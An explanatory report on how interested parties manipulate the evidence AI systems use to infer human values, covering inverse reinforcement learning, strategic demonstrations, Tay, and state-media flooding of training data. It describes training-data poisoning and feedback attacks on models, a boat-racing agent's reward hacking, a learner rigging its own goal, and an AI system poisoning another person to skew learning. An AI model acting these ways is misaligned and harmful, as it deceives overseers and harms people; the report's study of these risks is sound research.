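# Strategic manipulation of the evidence from which AI systems infer human values

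## What it means to infer values from evidence and to manipulate that evidence

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and is meant to help because people are bad at writing goals down. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which an AI system, rewarded for its score, never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave it points for crashing round in circles.

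The obvious evidence of people's values is what they say they want and what they do. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that neither is enough, because people often don't state what they really want and often don't choose rationally. Companies have still had to choose between the two. Netflix, for example, once used its customers' DVD ratings, but later found their viewing behaviour more useful for its business.

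In this report, the learner is the AI system, or its training process, that draws conclusions about human values. The record is everything available to the learner, including text, behaviour logs, reviews, court cases and public filings. An interested party is any person, firm, group or state that gains if the learner reaches a particular conclusion. Planted evidence is material that such a party produces or places to bring about that conclusion.

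### Working backwards from choices

The standard technique has an awkward name, inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse version starts from behaviour and searches for the reward that would explain it. To do so it needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual candidates, and one of the most common is "Boltzmann rationality", or in plainer words the noisy-choice formula. People mostly pick what they value more, but they slip, and they slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that comes to this:

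P(choice) = exp(β × value of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows without limit, the person's choice of the best option approaches certainty. The learner then combines this formula with Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from their choices. After the learner sees a choice, the probability of a hypothesis about those values is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of that choice if the hypothesis were true.

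For example, a commuter can go to work by train or by car, and the learner considers two hypotheses about her values. Under the first, the train is worth 1 to her and the car 0. Under the second, the values are reversed. The learner starts with even odds, and β is 1. If she prefers the train, the formula gives her a probability of e ÷ (e + 1), about 73%, of taking it on any one day. If she prefers the car, that probability is about 27%. Each train journey therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers the train by e, or about 2.7 (73/27), and each car journey divides them by the same amount.

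Over ten days she takes the train seven times and the car three times. The three car trips cancel out three of the train trips, leaving four, so the odds that she prefers the train are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The learner now assigns a 98% probability to that preference. If it can consider preferences of any size, not only these two, the best-fitting gap between train and car is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85.

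Much of that confidence comes from the value of β, which nobody observed. The same ten journeys give 88% if β is 0.5 and more than 99.9% if β is 2.

The problem extends beyond a single parameter. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function (what she wants) and a "planner" (everything, sensible or not, that turns wants into actions), and prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The commuter may like trains and choose fairly well, hate trains and choose perversely, or want nothing and follow a routine. All three explanations predict the same journeys, so watching her for another ten years would not help. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help either, they argue, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and the sensible one has a counterpart with every value reversed and about the same complexity. They call this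 argument semi-formal because complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. The learner therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, about how people err or what people could plausibly want, and it cannot get those from observation alone.

Researchers do supply such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), for example, models people as making particular kinds of systematic error and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not fundamental, because people construct them from reasons and values. A commuter might prefer the train to save money, for instance, or to keep the air clean. A manipulated record of behaviour need not look wrong, because some set of values will always fit it.

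### Reading text, reviews and rulings as choices

Jeon and colleagues extend this inference to other kinds of behavior, which make up most of the evidence. Their method uses the set of options the person was choosing from, often implicitly, and a "grounding" that links each option to outcomes the learner can value. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot would have done next. Someone who tells it "Do not go over the water" could have said something else, so the choice of words is also evidence. Shoes lined up by a front door are evidence too, because somebody made the effort to put them there.

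Jeon and colleagues' approach also applies to reviews and court rulings, though they discuss neither. A reviewer chooses to write a review rather than stay silent, then chooses one of five star ratings. A judge chooses one outcome over another within limits set by statutes and earlier cases, and some proposals treat the resulting body of law as especially good evidence of what a society values. The weak point in both cases is the set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can get an implicit set wrong because it never sees it, and a set of reviews doesn't record the satisfied customers who chose not to write one.

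### How a language model absorbs values

A large language model picks up values during training, although no step performs such a calculation or estimates what anyone wants. In the first and longest stage (pretraining), the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In later stages (post-training), developers shape its answers with examples and ratings.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement during post-training. One developer had built two of them with the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom". The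 team found the same split in the underlying pretrained models. Because they compared two whole model families, the result does not show which texts, if any, made the difference.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did vary the text. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on material that included roughly 1% synthetic stories about AI systems. Stories of well-behaved AI cut the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, while stories of badly behaved AI raised it only to 51%. After post-training, the model trained on the bad stories did better than the baseline. Text added during pretraining can therefore have lasting effects, though not always in the direction its author would expect. The study measured how AI systems behave and did not directly test what a model takes people to value.

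Research on post-training bears more directly on that question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. When the models answered directly, their answers to questions covered in training leaned further towards the larger group than the mixture did. On questions not covered in training, they leaned the same way, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data.

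There is a reasonable case that outsiders can have little influence this way. *Writing For The AIs*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that companies will impose neutrality on sensitive subjects such as religion, whatever the text contains. Even if they don't, it argues, one essay is a tiny fraction of all writing, and only someone prepared to publish 5,000 novels would have a noticeable effect. The love-and-freedom result suggests that companies do not completely override the text, although they are unlikely to make much effort to impose neutrality on that subject.

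The training layer is what a model has absorbed into its weights during training. Many systems also have a retrieval layer, which searches for documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge held in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. The same properties make planted evidence in the training layer hard to find and remove. In the retrieval layer, a single page can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a trivia question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first committed to their own answer, the rates fell to about 85% and 84%, and the models resisted more often on well-known facts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) disputes the assumption behind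 such deference, that retrieved text is the more reliable source, and cites a search engine that in 2024 advised users to put glue in pizza sauce.

These findings are about facts, and a model might be easier or harder to sway about what people value. The experiment also gave the model the false sentence directly, whereas an interested party would first have to get its page retrieved.

### The assumption that manipulation breaks

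In the commuter example, the learner assumed that the commuter chose her transport for the sake of the journey. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this the assumption that data is exogenous, meaning that what people do depends on them and on what is in front of them, not on the algorithm that will learn from it. Under this assumption, if someone skips a video, the platform concludes that they didn't care for it. But people know they are being watched and can change their behaviour in response. Cen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which over half of the users consciously adapted their behaviour to the algorithm. They also cite Uber drivers who cancelled low-paying rides they would normally have accepted, after learning that the company's system did not penalise cancellations.

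Once a person chooses strategically, the learner is applying the wrong formula, because the probability of a choice now depends on both her values and what she hopes the learner will conclude. A learner that leaves out the second factor will mistake strategic choices for real preferences. Cen and colleagues show that strategic behavior can help a platform in the short run if its interests and the user's are close enough. But it does lasting harm, because data gathered under one algorithm no longer predicts what people would do under another.

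Strategic manipulation occurs when an interested party produces, places or withholds evidence to move a learner's conclusion about values away from the one that undistorted evidence would support. An attempt counts even if it fails or isn't sinister. Manipulation takes four forms.

Fabrication means inventing evidence. Adding four invented car journeys to the commuter's log makes the count seven against seven and returns the learner to even odds. The best-known large-scale attempt concerns facts rather than values. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a network of some 150 websites that recycles material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One research group thought the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. It is unclear whether this worked. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) attributes chatbots'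 references to Kremlin disinformation to data voids rather than manipulation. Data voids are subjects with so few reliable sources that poor ones dominate.

Exaggeration means overstating a real preference. If the commuter takes the train nine times in ten to influence the learner, the best-fitting gap rises from 0.85 to 2.2. This helps her whenever the learner weighs her wishes against somebody else's. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of a TikTok user who "hearts" a video she doesn't enjoy because she likes its creator and wants to see more of their work.

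Manipulation by selection uses only true items and distorts the evidence through the choice of which ones to include. *Writing For The AIs* describes a well-connected man who planned to train AI on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics, and who invited the essay's author to suggest titles. The author could not name one. A less scrupulous adviser could have tilted the collection towards one school of thought without forging any of the texts.

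Suppression keeps evidence from the learner. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* also describes a Spotify user who ignores a song he likes because he fears getting too many others like it. Deleting four train journeys from the commuter's log leaves three journeys by each mode of transport, so the odds are even again. A learner using the noisy-choice formula draws the same conclusion whether four true journeys are suppressed or four false ones are invented.

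### What falls outside the definition

Records can also mislead when nobody intends them to. Gorman and Armstrong describe "negative engagement", clicks that people make because they can't find what they are looking for, which a system that counts clicks will treat as interest. The lopsided mixtures that Liu and colleagues studied can also arise without any developer favouring a group. Such unintended bias may do as much damage as a deliberate campaign, but it doesn't adapt to corrections the way people with a stake in the result do. Cen and colleagues sketch a platform that stops relying on the "like" button and instead measures how long people linger on a post, and its users respond by managing how they scroll.

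Persuasion that changes what people value differs from manipulating the evidence of their values. If a railway's advertising makes the commuter fond of trains, her log shows more train journeys and the learner correctly infers that she likes them. In the TikTok and Spotify examples, people's behaviour changes but their underlying preferences do not. Some cases are harder to classify. In *You Should Write More Online*, the essayist Gwern urges people to publish so that language models learn their values and preferences. Such writing is meant to influence the learner, but if the writers are sincere, it also adds true evidence to the record. Anyone who wants to filter it would find it hard to decide where advocacy becomes manipulation.

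Last, the learner may tamper with its own evidence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper, imagines an AI system whose goal depends on whether a coin shows heads or tails. The system can look at the coin, but it can also set the coin to whichever goal is easier to satisfy. To prevent this, the post proposes a condition called unriggability, which requires that nothing the system does change what it expects, on average, to conclude. Looking at the coin meets this condition because heads and tails remain equally likely until the system looks, but setting the coin violates it. A reader objects in the comments that a system with an unalterable goal of making its teacher smile would also meet the condition, yet would still have every reason to drug him. Even where the condition works, it restrains only the learner. If an outsider sets the coin to heads beforehand,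 a system that only looks at it meets the condition but still adopts the outsider's goal.

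## Why interested parties gain by distorting the evidence

A person who misleads an AI system that works for her alone gets worse help from it. If the commuter fakes a few car trips, the system that books her journeys will book more cars than she wants. Researchers model this arrangement as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot have the same goal but only the person knows what it is. She may still depart slightly from her usual behavior to teach the robot, for example by taking a route that makes her tastes more obvious, and she ends up better off.

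The Spotify user ignores a song he likes because the system overreacts to what he plays, even though it is picking songs for him. A learner with a better model of him would remove his reason to hide what he likes. When a learner serves several people who want different things, better inference no longer removes the motive to distort the evidence, because each of them can gain at the others' expense.

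*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies that situation. Each person has a private reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and gives the robot one demonstration, a sequence of actions from start to finish. The robot looks at all the demonstrations and then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person cares only about her own reward, so she picks the demonstration that will lead the robot to do what she wants.

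### Why no general rule makes honesty safe

Voting theorists had met this problem long before. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can stop people from gaining by misrepresenting what they want. Robots may behave partly at random, so the relevant version is the one Gibbard (1978) proved, in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, for procedures that involve chance.

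Gibbard calls a procedure straightforward if every participant, whatever she wants, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. Many later papers use the term "strategyproof", meaning that nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Gibbard proved that every straightforward procedure is either unilateral (only one person can affect the outcome), duple (only two outcomes are possible), or a lottery over procedures of these kinds. For example, drawing a name from a hat and obeying that person is straightforward, and so is a majority vote between two options fixed in advance.

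Fickinger and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations fits Gibbard's definitions. Each person picks one of a finite number of possible demonstrations, much as a voter casts a ballot, and the learning rule turns their picks into a lottery over things the robot might do. Any rule that considers several people's demonstrations and more than two possible outcomes will therefore sometimes reward a person for giving a misleading demonstration.

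The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise or whether anyone would notice them. One possible way to avoid its conclusion is to limit what people can want. Voting theorists often assume that each voter has a single favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it, and auction designers assume that participants can pay each other. Fickinger and colleagues reject both assumptions for their setting, because real tasks often have several good solutions and no money changes hands. They also show that the right lie is easy to compute, so computational difficulty wouldn't prevent manipulation either.

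### How far to exaggerate

Their learner uses the noisy-choice formula from the commuter example. It describes each demonstration by its features, which are things it can count, such as minutes spent on a train, and it looks for the values that best explain all the demonstrations together. The best-fitting values have a convenient property. A robot that acts on them will, on average, produce the same feature counts as the average demonstration. So a person who wants to bring that average to her own target should give:

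her evidence = N × her target − the sum of everyone else's evidence

N is the number of people giving demonstrations, and a demonstrator's target is what the robot would do if it served her alone. If no possible demonstration matches the answer, she gives the closest one she can. A computer can find that demonstration in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

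Suppose a town uses an AI system to decide how much traffic to let into the centre, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (no limits). The residents want 2, the shopkeepers want 7 and a delivery company wants 8, and the system averages the evidence they give it. If all three are honest, the result is 17 ÷ 3, or 5.67. To bring the average to 8, the delivery company would have to claim 3 × 8 − (2 + 7) = 15. That is off the scale, so it claims 10 and the result rises to 6.33. The company doesn't need to know exactly what the others have claimed, since 10 is its best answer whenever their total is 14 or less.

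The residents and shopkeepers can do the same calculation. The residents get a number below zero, so they claim 0, and the shopkeepers get 11, so they claim 10. The evidence is now 0, 10 and 10, and the result is 6.67. None of the three can do better by changing only their own claim. The residents are worse off than if everyone had been honest, but if they had stayed honest while the others exaggerated, the result would have been 7.33, which is even worse for them. Honest people can therefore end up exaggerating to protect themselves.

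It is less clear that the town as a whole has suffered. The new result is closer to what two of the three parties want, and the total distance between the result and their true positions has actually fallen, from 7.33 to 6.33. The more certain loss is of information. The shopkeepers now look exactly like the delivery company, and the learner would have received the same evidence from a town that was split between banning traffic and letting all of it in. (A learner that took the median would have settled on 7 and given the company nothing for exaggerating.)

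Misleading the learner doesn't always benefit the person who does it. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), simulated two people guiding a robot around a five-by-six grid with three features. The first person valued the first two features about equally. When the second person cared only about the first feature, the first person's best demonstration was honest. When the second person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the first person, a distorted demonstration worked better. The simulation involved no human subjects, so it shows when people have an incentive to mislead, but not how they respond to it.

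The same incentive exists in the post-training of language models, where annotators compare pairs of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how the system combines their judgements. Standard methods implicitly work much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival ranked below it. In such a count, an annotator can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

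### Making false evidence expensive

The way out that Fickinger and colleagues propose relies on people having to live with what they demonstrate. Someone who drives to work to fool a learner still has to sit in the traffic. They write each person's aim as:

β × the value to her of her own demonstration + the value to her of what the robot then does

Here β measures how much her own demonstration matters to her compared with the robot's action, unlike the β in the noisy-choice formula. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, they show, she does best by demonstrating honestly under any learning rule, as long as β is greater than M. In a single-step choice, any action other than her favourite is worth at least one point less to her, so she loses at least β by lying and gains at most M.

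When rewards need not be whole numbers, the bound becomes β > M ÷ γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any person's best and second-best options. This can require a large β. If rewards go up to 10 and someone's two favourite options differ by only 0.1, β has to exceed 100, because a person who is nearly indifferent gives up very little by lying. In the grid simulation, the strategic player had reason to be honest once β passed 100, and the total reward then rose considerably.

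The bounds have to cover every possible learning rule, and in particular cases far less is enough. Suppose the delivery company has to run as many vans as it claims to want, and loses β for each point it claims above 8. Each of those points moves the average a third of a point closer to the company's target. If the company values each point of movement in the average at one unit, it does best by being honest when β is above 1/3.

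Fickinger and colleagues also work out a voting example. Three voters choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. One voter values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two split their votes between her second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice gets her 0.4 for certain, so she votes for that instead of her favourite. If she also receives the value of whatever she votes for, so that β is 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a tactical vote is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still vote tactically, because a tactical vote is worth 0.9 to her and an honest one 0.83.

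The share of all possible sets of values that would sometimes give a voter reason to vote tactically falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1. Fickinger and colleagues' earlier version gives 1/9 as the share that the change removes, but working through the example confirms that 1/9 is the share that remains. Because this is a share of possible preferences, real elections may contain many more or many fewer voters with such values.

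Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the learner needs. Fickinger and colleagues mention two people who value three options at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and at 0, 0.4, 0.6. Each honestly demonstrates a favourite, so the learner never finds out how much they value the middle option, which has the highest total value.

The larger difficulty is that much of the record is as easy to falsify as to produce honestly. Journeys and purchases have consequences for the people who make them. But a web page praising traffic takes the same effort to write whether or not its author means it, and someone can invent a thousand commuters without anyone having to drive.

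### Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot designed to learn conversation from tweets, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems. The people talking to Tay knew they could manipulate it. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. And the pranksters wanted more offensive entertainment than other users did, which they got by sending many very extreme messages.

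They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter feeds, because swearing at work has consequences. This is plausible for the extreme messages, but those consequences would do less to limit the number of messages, a problem they largely set aside. A person running a thousand fake accounts does not face consequences at work for each one. Learning only from identifiable people would also exclude anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous.

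Tay is also an imperfect example of the theory. It learned a way of talking rather than an estimate of human values, and the pranksters presumably wanted to watch it misbehave more than to influence any such estimate. Still, it shows that people will make an effort to corrupt a learner's evidence even when the only reward is amusement.

### Is one contributor's influence too small to matter?

Most contributors have much less influence than the delivery company. Among a thousand parties with equal weight, raising one claim from 8 to 10 shifts the average by 0.002. Most people probably would not bother to distort their evidence for so small an effect, but honest people who might correct the record have equally little reason to do so.

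Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that the members of a large group will not voluntarily work for their common interest, even when they all agree on it, unless somebody compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. Each member gets only a small share of the benefit from her own effort, and she gets her share of what others achieve even if she does nothing. In a small group, however, one member's share may be large enough to justify the effort.

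*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes an example from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one man a thousand francs. Suppose producing one credible piece of evidence about the measure takes ten francs' worth of time. None of the thousand will spend ten francs to save one, while the man who gains could sensibly pay for dozens of pieces. The same would be true if the measure cost each of them five francs, and the record would then fill up with support for a measure that does five times as much harm as good. Companies are the obvious candidates to act like this man, though state media also have the means and the motive.

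Esteban and Ray dispute the view that small groups generally win. Each member of a large group may do less, but the group's total effort can still be greater because it has more members. They prove that larger groups have the better chance of winning, even when the winners have to divide the prize, if each person's cost of effort rises at least as fast as the square of the effort. If the cost rises more slowly, larger groups can still do better, provided that enough of the prize is something all the members can enjoy without dividing it. The cost of giving time rises steeply because each further hour is harder to spare. Money is often easier to keep spending, particularly for the rich, so Esteban and Ray expect the groups fighting over taxes and tariffs to be narrow and small.

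It isn't clear whether planting evidence favours larger or smaller groups. People who write reviews by hand have limited time, which favours a larger group that can share the work. A firm that generates text with software may pay no more for its ten-thousandth page than for its first, which favours a smaller group. On the other hand, when many people hold the same value, they don't have to divide the benefit of an AI system inferring it, so a larger group doesn't leave each member with less. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic organisations, which are among those most likely to care what an AI system concludes about values. His argument is therefore a better guide to commercial distortion than to moral campaigning.

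The objection also assumes that a person's influence is no greater than her share of the evidence. That holds for a simple average, but not for every learner. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under one existing method for learning from many annotators, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's construction, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets the result she wants by overstating a preference about something that no annotator, including her, cares about.

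That is a theoretical worst case, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a practical attack in which one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, changed how a model behaved for everybody. The attack planted false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits, so it doesn't establish that values are as easy to shift.

### More decisions, a larger prize

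A company that misleads a learner once can benefit every time the learner acts on its conclusion. In Fickinger and colleagues' earlier version, people give less weight to the demonstration itself the more often the robot acts. Suppose each point of exaggeration costs the delivery company one unit. If the learner makes a single decision, each point gains the company only a third of a unit, so the company does better by being honest. If the same conclusion sets the rules for ten streets, each point gains it more than three units, and the company still bears the cost only once. The cost-of-lying remedy therefore gets weaker as people hand more decisions to the AI system.

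The gain from distorting the evidence doesn't grow equally for everyone. Suppose a thousand towns share one learner, which sets a single traffic level for all of them. Each town has its own residents and shopkeepers, but the same delivery company works in every town, so there are 2,001 parties. A residents' association used to have a third of the influence over the one decision it cared about, and now has about a two-thousandth. The delivery company's influence over each decision has shrunk just as much, but it cares about all thousand decisions, so a point of exaggeration now gains it about half a unit in total, up from a third. Pooling the towns has given the company more reason to exaggerate and left the residents with almost no reason to do anything.

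The imbalance may be greater with language models, because the number of people who consult a model can rise a hundredfold without matching growth in the text it learned from. But developers also have more reason to protect that text as more depends on it, so a larger reward for manipulation does not necessarily make it more successful.

### When the interested party is another AI system

Giving each person a separate assistant would remove her reason to mislead it, but the assistants could then have reasons to mislead each other. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people in a pandemic, each with an AI system that makes vaccines. The two people want different mixtures of two types of vaccine, and each system has to learn from its own human which mixture to make. One system can poison the other system's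 human so that she gives no feedback. It has an incentive to do so because this changes what her system learns, and therefore which mixture it makes. The system that poisons her is suppressing evidence in a very crude way while faithfully serving its own human.

Ward's suggested remedy is a "shared value prior", in which each system starts by assuming that all humans want similar things. The other person's choices then give the system evidence about what its own human wants, so it may learn more by watching the other person than by silencing her. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this incentive is temporary at best, because a system that has learned all it can has nothing more to gain from watching. Ward accepted the point. He also notes that the assumption may be false and could lead a system to interrogate the other person.

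He adds a result that applies beyond vaccines. If a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care who behaves in which way, an observer can learn nothing about a person's preferences from her behaviour. This is true even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer cannot tell whether it has. In practice, manipulators are rarely so powerful, and an observer who knows how they work can recover part of the lost information. For instance, the observer might know that some people are easier to manipulate into certain behaviour than others.

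## Flooding the text that models are trained on

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. A government, company or campaign that wants a model to reach a particular conclusion can publish large amounts of material and hope that developers train on some of it. Researchers have looked most closely at two cases. The Chinese state scripts much of the country's news, apparently without AI in mind, while the Russian network Pravda may be targeting chatbots. The evidence in both cases is about political slant and factual claims, and bears only indirectly on what models conclude about people's values.

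### From a web page to a model's answer

Planted text usually enters training data through Common Crawl, a public archive that saves about two billion web pages a month and supplies many AI developers. Waight, Yang and colleagues explain in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that its crawler visits a quasi-random sample of addresses from a much larger list and doesn't follow links from those pages. A site with more pages on the list therefore has more chances to be included in the archive.

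DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) how the Pravda sites make their pages easier to crawl. They publish a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers may visit, and a sitemap that lists their pages. Text must also be in a page's underlying code to reach the archive, because the crawler saves that code without running the scripts that would load more text.

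Developers then filter the archive. Meta, for example, scores pages for quality and discards some before training. Smaller developers often start from a dataset that somebody else has cleaned. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers did not crawl the web themselves. They removed pages from blacklisted domains and otherwise relied on the datasets' suppliers, for instance to have respected copyright opt-outs.

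Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, should limit flooding because it reduces ten thousand identical pages to one. But copies can survive if their wording differs enough or they are in different languages. The TildeOpen team found that its model could partly reproduce a long Estonian medical text. That text appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of parallel translations, and there were further versions in other languages.

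Text that survives all this may still leave little trace. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with six billion parameters could recite only about 1% of its training data, though larger models memorise more, and all models memorise repeated text better. A model may have trained on an article it can't recite, and even if it can recite the article word for word, it won't necessarily give answers that agree with it. Post-training can also change which parts of its training a model draws on when it answers.

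### State-scripted news in Chinese datasets

In the first of six studies, Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The dataset has been cleaned and deduplicated, and contains nearly 190 million documents in Chinese. The team compared it with two collections of articles. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought.

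The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. To choose the threshold, they asked two research assistants to judge whether copying had taken place between pairs of documents. For pairs just above the threshold, one assistant saw copying in 86% of cases and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly that rate. Of the documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

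The team says 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this somewhat overstates the state's reach because it counts Wikipedia by web address and state media by wording. Many sites copy Wikipedia, and deduplication may have kept the copy and removed the original. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state articles, the ratio fell to 12. This figure is better, and it is still large given that the two collections were of similar size.

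Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents contained only sections of state text, often on pages that mixed unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is that official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, whether or not officials order it. A developer who blocked every government domain would therefore still train on most of these documents.

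CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

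Some of these are stock political phrases, which a model could have learned from a speech, a school essay or a company's website. To check whether the models had also seen whole articles, the researchers tested them on three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts, and the models reproduced some of those too. The study is good evidence that state text was in the training data, but it can't show how much was there or whether it changed any answers.

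### Does the text change the answers?

For this study, the team needed a model it could train itself, so it chose Meta's Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on very little Chinese text. The team continued pretraining three versions, each on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages with the matches from the first study removed. After the same instruction training in English, each version answered 144 prompts about Chinese politics.

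GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra documents had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the new answer nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less than scripted news did. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both said yes. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

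The result probably overstates what happens in commercial training. Models tend to be influenced most by the text they saw last, and in this experiment the state text came near the end. State text also made up all of the extra Chinese text that one version of the model received, but it makes up under 2% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present it only as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism.

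The fourth study looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If a model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should make those answers more favourable to the government than its answers in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine judges couldn't tell which language each was written in. The judges picked the answer originally written in Chinese as the more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

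When another AI model judged the answers, the gap appeared in four models and was wider in the larger ones. Answers in Chinese were more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, they were more favourable 68.8% of the time for the smaller Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

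Chinese text might be more favorable to the Chinese government even without state interference, because people often write more warmly about their own country. The Llama experiment partly answers this objection, since scripted news had more effect than unscripted news on the same subjects. But it doesn't show how much of the gap in the commercial models is due to scripting.

Control over the developer can also produce a slant. The team compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. But *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open-weight models, including some adapted for Ukrainian or Russian, on Russian disinformation, and found that a model's origin mattered less than the make-up of its training text, the languages that text covered and the form of the prompt.

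### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Most writing in that language about the country's politics comes from inside the country, so the effect of government control over the media should show up clearly. The researchers put 4,941 prompts to four models, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

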